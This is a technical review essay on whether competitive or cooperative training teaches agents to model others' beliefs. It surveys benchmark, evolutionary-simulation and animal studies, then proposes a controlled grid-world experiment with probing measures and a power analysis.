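Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, replayed ten games between human teams and Eve, with different models playing Eve. Claude 3.7, reasoning at length before it answered, intercepted 14 codes on average over the ten games, while the older Llama 3.1 70B intercepted about eight. But a program that only compared each new hint with the average meaning of the earlier ones intercepted eight or nine. Eve can evidently match Llama's score by comparing words, without considering what Alice is thinking.

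The researchers also paused games to ask about beliefs. In one test, they told Eve the keywords and asked what a second eavesdropper, who had not seen them, would have guessed. Most models correctly ruled out the real keywords, and Llama did slightly better than Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1. When the answer had to match the model's own guess from before it saw the keywords, no model was right more than 10% of the time.

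In another test, Alice predicted what Eve would guess from Alice's hints. Every model except Llama predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, but she did so only about 52% of the time. They predicted this even for the first turn, when Eve had no earlier hints and a 1 in 24 chance of guessing correctly. A reminder that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference. If Alice really thought that Eve would guess the code, she should have chosen other hints.

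The results are more mixed than Lupu and colleagues suggest. They conclude that newer reasoning models are significantly worse than older ones at these tasks, and the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* repeats the claim. But the older models' advantage comes largely from Llama, and Llama predicted Eve's exact guess less often than the other models did, probably because always naming the correct code is right about half the time. Still, Claude 3.7 played better than Llama but was worse at judging what Eve could know.

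These models all date from 2024 or early 2025. There seem to be no published results from Decrypto's belief tests or the hide-and-seek diagnostics for models newer than GPT-5.4, so current frontier models may do much better.

### What training changes inside a player

Comparing finished models can't show how learning a game changes a model. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) followed small language models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) as they learned Tic-Tac-Toe by reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded the models for naming the best move on a given board, calculated by searching every possible continuation.

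After training, the models found the best move 27% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and how the board was presented. Untrained models that had to answer in the same format found it at most 8% of the time. But probes on the best model's activations recovered almost exactly the same information before and after training. Even before training, the probes could perfectly decode whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. The scores for symmetry and for the strategic situation, such as having to block a line, had room to improve but changed by no more than 0.005.

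The prominence of each fact changed. In the middle layers, the model's activations came to separate boards mainly by the stage of the game, which anyone can work out by counting the marks. The model also didn't treat equivalent positions alike. When Nagar and Tan rotated or reflected a board, it chose the corresponding move little more than half the time.

The researchers then used activation patching to find which layers determined the model's move. They took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board to the other. Patching near the end of the network switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same patch had no effect in the middle layers, where training had reorganized the activations most. A probe of that reorganization would therefore have found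 something that did not determine the move.

The models trained without an opponent, and Tic-Tac-Toe has no hidden information, so they had no beliefs to track. The closest they came to modeling another player was recognizing that the player was about to complete a line. Learning to play better did not make this recognition easier to decode.

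## What do direct comparisons of competition and cooperation show?

To compare competition with cooperation directly, researchers change how players earn points and keep everything else as similar as possible. They can make this change while agents are learning, over generations of simulated evolution, or only when testing finished agents. An incentive can teach an agent something only if it is present during learning, and it can favor a trait only if it is present during selection. Changing the incentive only at test time shows when agents use abilities they already have.

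### Five depths of reasoning

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, varied the incentive during simulated evolution. Their agents differ only in how deeply they reason about each other. A level-0 agent uses the other player's past choices to estimate how likely each next choice is, which is action prediction. A level-1 agent, on the fifth rung of the seeker's ladder, assumes that the other player is at level 0, works out what that player has come to expect, and uses this to predict and respond to its choice. A level-2 agent allows for both lower levels and has to learn which one it faces. The levels continue in this way up to level 4.

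The agents played a competitive game, hide-and-seek with the rules of matching pennies, and a cooperative one, the battle of the sexes. In the battle of the sexes, two players prefer different options, such as the cinema and a concert, but both would rather go to the same place than go alone. Their interests partly conflict, so this is a mixed-motive game rather than a common-payoff game.

Every pairing of levels played 512 rounds, and the researchers repeated each match 500 times.

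| | Hide-and-seek | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Two different levels | The deeper reasoner wins | Both players predict well and coordinate |
| Two agents at level 0, or two at level 1 | Predictions no better than guessing | Predictions no better than guessing, poor coordination |
| Two agents at the same level, 2 or higher | Predictions no better than guessing | Accurate predictions, good coordination |
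| Levels that survive evolution | Only level 4 | A mixture of levels 1 and 2 |

In hide-and-seek, a level-0 agent was almost always wrong about a level-1 agent's next move. In the battle of the sexes, a level-0 agent predicted a level-1 partner well, presumably because the partner gained nothing by surprising it. The agents that did best in that game were level-1 agents whose partners reasoned more deeply than they did.

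In the battle of the sexes, two level-2 agents coordinated because they misjudged each other. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner is at a lower level, so neither could recognize the other as level 2. One came to believe that its partner was at level 0, and the other that its partner was at level 1. They then behaved like agents of different levels, which coordination required. Each predicted the other's actions accurately despite being wrong about how the other was thinking.

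To simulate evolution, Devaine and colleagues let each level spread according to its average payoff. If *x*ᵢ is the share of the population at level *i*, *f*ᵢ is that level's average payoff and *f* is the average for the whole population, the share changes at the rate

*x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f*).

Level-0 agents died out in both games unless matches lasted only one round. Competition and cooperation therefore both favored agents that model how the other player learns, though competition favored deeper models. The result for cooperation fits the landmark-covering agents, which encoded where their teammates were heading without ever having faced an opponent. When the population played a mixture of the two games, the surviving levels fell once the share of cooperative play was high enough, and longer matches lowered the share needed. Players that always used an equilibrium strategy did not survive under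 any mixture.

This kind of model also can't explain how a new level arises, because the formula gives a rate of change of zero when *x*ᵢ is zero. The researchers wrote all five levels, and evolution could only select among them. Level 4 probably won hide-and-seek because there was no level 5. The simulation shows which existing ability an incentive would preserve, but not whether an agent without that ability would develop it. We would need to know that to say that competition teaches the ability.

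### Is it the rivalry or the unpredictability?

de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, suggest a reason why depth matters more in competition. Rivals gain by being hard to predict, which defeats agents that only learn from past behavior. Teammates gain by being easy to predict, so simple learning works well enough. The researchers report that deeper reasoning had brought smaller benefits in cooperative than in competitive games in earlier simulations, both their own and those of Devaine and colleagues.

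The test used Colored Trails, a negotiation game played on a board of 25 colored tiles. A player moves to a neighboring tile by handing in a chip of that tile's color. Players earn 50 points for reaching the goal, lose 10 for each step they fall short of it, and earn 5 for each unused chip. Two proposers each offer a trade to a responder at the same time, and the responder accepts the better offer or neither.

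Suppose that without a trade the responder would end up two steps short of her goal with three chips left, a score of −20 + 15 = −5. One proposed trade would get her to her goal with one chip left, for 55 points, and the other would get her there with none, for 50, so she accepts the first. A proposer therefore wants to offer slightly more than its rival, and needs to forecast the rival's offer. Everybody can see all the goals and chips, so nobody has to infer another player's goal.

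Level-0 proposers learn from experience which offers the responder accepts, while level-1 proposers put themselves in the other players' positions. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same for about a thousand games, a level-0 proposer facing a level-0 rival gained 14.8 points from negotiating, and a level-1 proposer gained 16.8. When everything changed from game to game, the level-0 proposer gained nothing and the level-1 proposer gained 22.0. Second- and third-order reasoning brought further benefits, but fourth-order reasoning did not.

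This experiment varied predictability but not the incentive, since the payoff rules stayed the same throughout. It supports the explanation only indirectly. If the explanation is right, though, competition is just one source of unpredictability, and a cooperative game with changing boards or partners could also favor modeling. Results from the agents that Weis and colleagues trained with varied co-players also suggest this.

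The level-0 proposers were also easy to beat because they learned about each board separately, and there are 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, ways to color one. A neural network could have generalized from similar boards. Krebbers tried this in a bachelor's thesis, *How Theory of Mind outperforms associative learning*, using a two-player version with fewer boards. Agents with an added theory-of-mind module usually earned more than plain learners, but not in every condition, and they had limited success at inferring their opponents' goals. The module also simulated the opponent's reply to each possible offer, so looking one step ahead may have helped more than knowing what the opponent wanted.

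In the unchanging game, de Weerd and colleagues found something like Humphrey's ratchet. A proposer gained by reasoning more deeply than its rival. But when both proposers moved from level 0 to level 2, they mostly used the extra reasoning to outbid each other, so each proposer's gain fell slightly, to 14.4 points, while the responder's rose from 21.4 to 28.1.

### Networks that evolve their own structure

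In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) evolved small neural networks without supplying any reasoning levels. Mutations could add or remove neurons, up to ten for computation and ten for memory. Each network saw both players' payoffs from the previous round and decided whether to cooperate. Its chance of reproducing depended on its average payoff minus a penalty for its number of neurons, so extra neurons helped only if they raised the payoff by more than the added penalty.

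The networks evolved in one of two repeated games:

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 5 each |
| Both defect | 2 each | 1 each |
| Only one cooperates | 1 for the cooperator, 7 for the defector | 2 for the cooperator, 8 for the defector |

The important difference between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game is the best response to a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma it is better to defect too, while in the snowdrift game it is better to cooperate alone than for nobody to cooperate.

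Over 50,000 generations, selection for extra neurons was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected in a single round. Networks that responded to the other player, much as tit-for-tat does, could cooperate with cooperators and avoid being exploited. In the snowdrift game, selection for extra neurons grew stronger as these networks became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only once at least half of all moves were cooperative. Some networks learned to stop cooperating with constant defectors, and others cooperated at first and then defected. McNally and colleagues call the result a Machiavellian arms race.

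Such a race therefore doesn't need a zero-sum game. But both games have mixed motives, so the study doesn't show whether pure competition would have produced more neurons than pure cooperation. The number of neurons measures capacity, and a network could use extra capacity to remember a longer run of payoffs without representing anything about the other player's goals.

Reasoning about others can also be an advantage in other evolutionary models where interests only partly conflict. In *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024), reasoning of limited depth evolves in the Centipede Game, where players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let it continue. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that cooperates with those it infers are like itself, and cooperation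 emerged in their simulations. Like Devaine and colleagues, they built in the ability to reason about others and studied what happened to it.

### Chimpanzees and hidden food

The best-known evidence that competition brings out social reasoning comes from animals. In *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, Hare and Tomasello (2004) gave chimpanzees cooperative and competitive versions of two tasks. In the object-choice task, the chimpanzee had to use another individual's behavior to find hidden food. In the other, it had to discriminate between locations. Over four experiments, the chimpanzees did better at both tasks when competing.

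The main alternative explanation is that the cooperative version requires a different inference. In the usual object-choice task, a human looks or points at the container with the food. Herrmann (2006) suggests that apes can follow the gesture but don't realize that the human means to inform them. When a competitor goes for a container, apes can tell where the food is if they understand that the competitor wants it. On this account, chimpanzees are no worse at reading goals when cooperating, but they don't expect help. Competition may also make them try harder, which would improve their performance without changing how they read others.

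Later results don't show a general advantage for competition. MacLean and Hare (2015) report that bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures. In another experiment, chimpanzees and bonobos had to make their choices visible to a partner or hide them from a competitor. They did markedly better with the partner, while children did better with the competitor. Comparisons between species are no clearer. According to Inserm, the French medical research institute, a primate study involving Daunizeau found that brain size explained the evolution of theory of mind better than the complexity of social groups did.

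These experiments change the incentive only at test time. By then, a chimpanzee has had years of experience with both rivals and allies, so its performance can't show which kind of experience taught it to understand others.

### Telling a model to help or to mislead

Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, also varied the incentive only at test time. They tested 11 vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Two characters run by the same model share a virtual room with two boxes. One, Marie, knows which box contains a treasure. The other has ten rounds to find this out from her movements, gaze, facial expressions and answers to three questions, and then opens whichever box is closer.

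The researchers combined two modes with two levels of theory of mind. In cooperative mode, Marie should help the other player find the treasure, and in competitive mode she should prevent it. At level 0 she acts on her own preferences, so even when competing she should walk to the treasure and reveal its location. At level 1 she should take the other player's beliefs into account and, when competing, lead the player to the empty box.

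The main score is the share of trials that end as the condition predicts. No model's score changed significantly with the mode, but this doesn't show that the models ignored it, since a perfect player would score 100% in every condition. The separate measures of behavior are more informative, and in most tests of them neither the mode nor the level had a significant effect. The mode affected facial expressions in five vision-language models and gaze in another, but in none of the 11 did it reliably affect whether Marie moved toward the treasure. In nearly every condition, the other player's choice of box was unrelated to where the treasure was.

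A comparison program with a built-in theory-of-mind module produced the predicted outcome in 70% to 92% of trials. When the program's Marie competed at level 0, the other player's choices strongly agreed with her movements and gaze, while at level 1 they tended to go against them, as expected if she was misleading the player. The task is therefore possible, at least for a program designed to connect beliefs with actions.

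The failures are weaker evidence about the models' social reasoning. Some models hardly moved the characters. Even a clear signal from Marie could fail, because the same model also played the other player and had to interpret it. All the models were open and had at most 15 billion parameters, making them far smaller than the strongest current systems.

Most importantly, nobody trained these models to compete or cooperate in the game. Yan and colleagues set the mode by changing how much Marie liked the other player. Her instructions told her to help a player she liked and allowed her to mislead one she didn't. This changed the input to an already trained network, not its weights. If a model had predicted the other player better in competitive mode, the instructions might only have drawn out an ability it had learned from cooperative conversations. If it had predicted equally well in both modes,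 it could still have learned that ability through competition.

The researchers did train two models further by having them imitate the comparison program's actions. The smaller model's score in the deception condition rose from about 0.4 to 0.7, but both models got worse at cooperating. This training rewarded neither helping nor misleading. Yan and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning with a reward based on which box the other player finally opens. One copy of a model could then learn to help and another to mislead, and researchers could compare what each had learned about the other player. None of these studies made that comparison. The Capture the Flag researchers came closer, but they compared only the scores of agents trained with and without opponents.

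## What experiment would isolate the effect of competition?

The Capture the Flag agents that trained with opponents and those that trained without them also played different games. Even a full set of probes would not have shown that rivalry caused a difference between them. Competitive and cooperative training tend to differ in at least seven other ways, and each can create a false effect or hide a real one:

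- Hidden information. Poker players have to infer each other's cards, while the teammates covering landmarks could see nearly everything. An agent might learn more about others in a competitive game just because there is more to infer. Comparing Go with Hanabi would bias the result the other way.
- Variety of partners. An agent that meets many rivals but only one teammate has a reason to tell its rivals apart, as the experiment by Weis and colleagues suggests. If the teammates are the varied ones, a real advantage of competition may not show.
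- Partners that keep changing. Rivals that learn keep giving each other new problems, while teammates can settle on a convention. An apparent effect of competition could come from change alone. Change can also hide an effect, because an agent may learn to ignore a partner whose behavior shifts too fast to follow.
- Difficulty. An agent that nearly always succeeds has little left to learn, and one that nearly always fails gets too little reward to learn from. Either problem could affect only one arm (one side of the comparison).
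- Shared weights. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), every language-model agent runs the same policy and differs from the others only in a public role. As in Cao's corridor experiment, an agent may then predict its partner from its own habits. That would flatter cooperation if only teammates shared a network, and could mask a difference if everybody did.
- A critic that sees everything. A critic with access to all the players' private information can teach a policy network to respond to signs of it. This creates a difference if only one arm has such a critic. If both do, the critic may teach what competition would otherwise have taught.
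- Human text. Language models train on countless accounts of people bluffing and helping each other. Calling the other player an opponent may draw out an ability that the model already had, and a model that starts out good may have no room to improve.

### One game, two incentives

The design proposed here removes most of these differences by changing a single number. Two agents, A and B, start in the center of a 13-by-13 grid. Four sites lie six squares from the center, one in the middle of each edge. In each episode, the environment picks one site at random as the target and shows it only to B. The agents can always see each other. B moves one square per turn and A moves up to two. The episode ends when either agent enters the target or time runs out. A earns 1 point if it gets there first and nothing otherwise, including in a tie.

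B's reward depends only on A's:

*r*(B) = *s* · *r*(A).

The game is common-payoff in the cooperative arm (*s* = 1) and zero-sum in the competitive arm (*s* = −1). A has the same reward rule, view of the grid and kind of network in both arms. Competition can therefore affect what A learns only through B's behavior, specifically whether B reveals or conceals the target and whether it keeps adapting to A.

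The speeds stop a competitive B from simply hiding what it knows. If B stands still, A can check one site after another and will find the target within 21 turns. If B walks straight to the north site, it arrives on turn 6, but A can watch for two turns and still get there on turn 5. B might do better with a feint, taking two steps north and then turning toward the east site, which it reaches on turn 10. If A falls for the feint and continues to the north site, it doesn't reach the east site until turn 11. If A instead ignored B and guessed, it would reach its first site on turn 3, but that site would be wrong three times out of four, and a B that walked straight to the target would get there before A could try another.

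A cooperative B has to show A where the target is without arriving first. B could do this by walking toward the target and stopping short, or by using a private code in which two steps east mean the north site. Agents that always train together could easily develop such a code.

The setup can remove most of the remaining confounds. A and B would have separate networks with memory, which would start from random weights and never be trained on text. Each agent's critic would see only what that agent sees. Unlike the agents that Oguntola and colleagues trained, neither would earn a bonus for predicting the other, since such a bonus could teach modeling in both arms.

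The difference in difficulty is harder to remove, because an opponent inherently makes A's task harder. One remedy is to add a group in which B cooperates but the environment replaces some of its moves with random ones, making B hard to predict even though it isn't trying to be. The researchers would raise the share of random moves until A succeeded about as often as it does against a competitive B.

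### Freezing the partner

Suppose A learns more about B in the competitive arm. That could be because B concealed information, or because B kept finding new ways to beat whatever A had learned. To separate these explanations, the researchers would stop B's learning at the end of training and train new A agents against the frozen B. A frozen competitive B still feints, but it can't invent a new feint when A learns to recognize the old one. *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (2021) uses a related procedure, training one agent while the other stays fixed so that the learner has a stable environment.

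This second stage can also test the effect of variety among the B agents. Some of the new A agents would train with a single frozen B, and others with eight frozen Bs from separate training runs. Including the random-moves group, that makes seven groups.

| B's incentive during its own training | Is B still learning? | Partners per A |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Yes | 1 |
| Competitive | Yes | 1 |
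| Cooperative | No | 1 |
| Competitive | No | 1 |
| Cooperative | No | 8 |
| Competitive | No | 8 |
| Cooperative, plus random moves | No | 1 |

Freezing B also means that a new A faces a fully trained opponent from its first episode, whereas the original A started against an untrained B that learned alongside it. If the advantage of competition disappeared in the second stage, the lack of a gradually improving opponent could be the reason. The researchers could check this by training new A agents against saved versions of B from another training run, in their original order. B would then change over time without adapting to the new A.

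### Does the game reward modeling?

A would have little reason to learn about B in either arm if it could do just as well by ignoring B. In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (2022), Sclar, Neubig and Bisk tried to build an environment, SymmToM, in which an agent can't do well without modeling others. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists SymmToM among the most interesting approaches to machine theory of mind.

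In SymmToM, three or four agents walk around a grid and collect pieces of information. On each turn, an agent can move and say one piece that it knows, but only agents in neighboring squares hear it. Every agent can see the whole grid, so it may see two others meet without knowing what they told each other. Agents earn reward for hearing something new and for telling others something new. An agent that has every piece can go to its own "recharge base", where it earns a large reward and forgets everything it learned from others.

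Sclar and colleagues require that all agents in such an environment have the same possible actions, that none sees everything, that each can at least partly observe the others, and that agents benefit from gathering information in a way that depends on what others know. The game with A and B is not symmetric, because only B knows the target and the agents move at different speeds. Only A has to model the other agent.

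To check that modeling matters, the researchers trained an "oracle" that receives a list of what every agent knows. Over 12 versions of the game, it earned 127% more on average than an agent without memory. Part of that gain comes from having a record of the past, since adding memory alone also helped. The gain varied widely between versions. With four agents, a small grid and four pieces of information, the oracle averaged 70 points and the best other trained agent 40. With three agents and three pieces on the same grid, the oracle scored 42 and the agent without memory 40, so knowing what others knew barely helped. In one version, an agent that had to estimate others' knowledge beat the oracle by 61 points to 40, which can happen if the oracle doesn't learn to use its extra information.

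The same check would take few resources in the game with A and B. The researchers would train one A that can see the target and another that can't see B. The difference between their scores is the most that A could gain by interpreting B's behavior. If pilot runs showed a small difference in either arm, the researchers would have to change the speeds or the layout before continuing.

SymmToM can't settle the question about competition, because its best agents mostly use a table of who knows what, which the designers built in, and they train with MADDPG, whose critic receives all the agents' observations. Sclar and colleagues suggest a competitive version in which the first agent to use its base a set number of times ends the episode and gets a reward, while the others get a penalty. This would change every agent's reward and the length of the game along with the incentive. A closer match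 to the proposal would keep one agent's reward unchanged and give the others a bonus or a penalty whenever that agent scores. With that change, SymmToM would be a useful second environment for checking whether a result depended on some quirk of the four sites.

### Four measures

A's score in training is useless for comparing the arms, because one B helps and the other hinders. Every A should therefore face the same test partners: B agents from both arms that it never trained with, and a few simple programs. If *S* is A's success rate with them, a convenient score is

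(*S* − *S*(blind)) / (*S*(told) − *S*(blind)),

where *S*(blind) is the success rate of the agent that can't see B and *S*(told) that of the agent that can see the target. With success rates of 25% for the blind agent, 100% for the informed one and 70% for A, the score is 45/75 = 0.6. Unfamiliar partners also expose private codes. Sclar and colleagues warn that agents trained together may give movements special meanings, which makes their behavior hard to interpret.

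Probes trained on A's hidden state would test whether it encodes the target, with the same probes trained on the raw history of both agents' positions as a baseline. Every A should process the same recorded episodes. Otherwise, the target would be easier to decode in the cooperative arm, where B's movements reveal it. Control tasks would guard against probes that memorize.

Researchers would then test whether A uses the information by changing the hidden state to encode a different site and comparing the effect with that of random changes.

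The last measure tests whether A keeps track of B's false beliefs. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) showed in *Machine Theory of Mind* that a network can pass a similar test, based on the Sally-Anne task, in which a character doesn't know that somebody has moved an object. But they trained their network as an observer to model other agents, whereas A is a player and isn't rewarded for getting B's beliefs right.

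In some training episodes, a light flashes before the agents move, and the target switches to the opposite site. B sees the flash and heads for the new target, so A could succeed without learning what the flash means. A therefore needs to practice alone occasionally, in episodes where it sees the original target and has to account for the switch. In other training episodes, a screen briefly blocks B's view, but never during a flash.

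The test combines the flash and the screen for the first time. B walks two steps north in every trial. If B saw the flash, the target is in the north. If the screen blocked B's view, B is heading for the old target and the real one is in the south. A's score is how often it goes south when B missed the flash, minus how often it goes south when B saw it. A scores zero if it always follows B or always goes the other way after a flash. The score also controls for any distrust of straight walks that agents learned through competitive training, since B makes the same moves in both kinds of trial.

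A low score would be weaker evidence than a high one, because the combination of flash and screen is new to A and might just confuse it. Sclar and colleagues had a similar problem when they held some agents still to create particular situations, because an agent that sees another standing still might conclude that the other isn't worth approaching.

### What each explanation predicts

| If A learns to model B because... | ...the results should show |
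|---|---|
| B conceals the target | Competition ahead with both learning and frozen partners, and ahead of the random-moves group |
| B keeps adapting | Competition ahead with learning partners, but less so or not at all with frozen ones |
| The task is hard | The random-moves group level with the group facing one frozen competitive B |
| Partners vary | Eight partners better than one, whatever B's incentive |
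| B knows something useful | Every group well above the blind agent, with little difference between the arms |

Cooperation could also teach A to model other agents better than competition does. A helpful B makes its movements easy to interpret, and an A that has learned to interpret them may do better with unfamiliar agents. A competitive B might conceal the target so well that A stops watching B and guesses, much as the foraging agents gave up on their early, noisy opponent models.

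The measures could give different results. If competition improved the decoding of the target but not the false-belief score, it would have taught A to infer a hidden goal, the third rung of the seeker's ladder, but not to track beliefs.

### How many training runs?

The experiment compares ways of training, so each training run counts as one observation, no matter how many test episodes it produces. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to one rat in a maze. A thousand trials with the same rat show very little about how much rats differ.

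Let *σ* be the standard deviation of a measure between runs of the same kind, and Δ the difference between the arms that the researchers want to detect. The number of runs needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (*σ*/Δ)².

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. For a difference of one standard deviation, *n* = 2 × 7.84 ≈ 16. Halving the difference quadruples *n* to about 63. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to reinforcement learning with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and finds that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per arm and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99.

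Simulations in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) give similar results. A standard test detected a difference of one standard deviation 27% of the time with five runs per condition, 55% with ten and 86% with 20. Several of the multi-agent experiments on modeling others had only three to five runs per condition, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size.

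Small samples also produce false positives. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), the same three researchers compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm and found a significant difference (*p* = 0.031). They recommend at least 20 pilot runs to estimate the standard deviation. With only five, researchers could underestimate it and plan for 7 runs when they need 17.

Sixteen runs per arm would be enough for the basic comparison, but not for the second stage. Testing whether freezing B reduces the advantage of competition means comparing two differences, each with its own error, which doubles the requirement to 4 × 7.84 ≈ 32 runs per group. The extra runs also narrow the uncertainty if the arms show no difference. With 16 runs per arm, a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations in either direction, and with 32 the margin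 is about 0.5.

Testing four measures makes a false positive more likely than testing one. Colas and colleagues describe the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Here it would raise the basic requirement from 16 runs to 23. Naming one main measure in advance would avoid the extra runs.

Averages may be the wrong thing to compare if agents learn to model B in some runs but not in others. In one example from Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of runs failed badly, so a sample of ten runs had a 60% chance of containing no such failures. SymmToM had the opposite pattern. On a test of whether an agent remembers what it has heard, one type of agent averaged 23% success over nine runs, but its best run succeeded every time.

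If modeling appeared in one in five competitive runs and one in twenty cooperative runs, the researchers would need about 73 runs per arm to detect the difference reliably. They should also plot every run, because the interquartile mean, a common way to summarize erratic results, drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and would exclude every run in which modeling had appeared.

Both arms also need equally careful tuning. Patterson and colleagues show that an algorithm can look much worse than it is when it uses settings chosen for another task, and advise trying the same number of settings for every algorithm in a comparison. The researchers could also pair runs across the two arms, giving both runs in a pair the same initial weights and sequence of targets. This removes some of the noise from the comparison if the paired results stay correlated.

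The proposed experiment has seven groups of 32 runs, or 224 in total. Sclar and colleagues report about 4,500 hours of computing for what appear to be 648 runs, or roughly seven hours each. At that rate, the experiment would take about 1,600 hours, not counting pilot runs and tuning.
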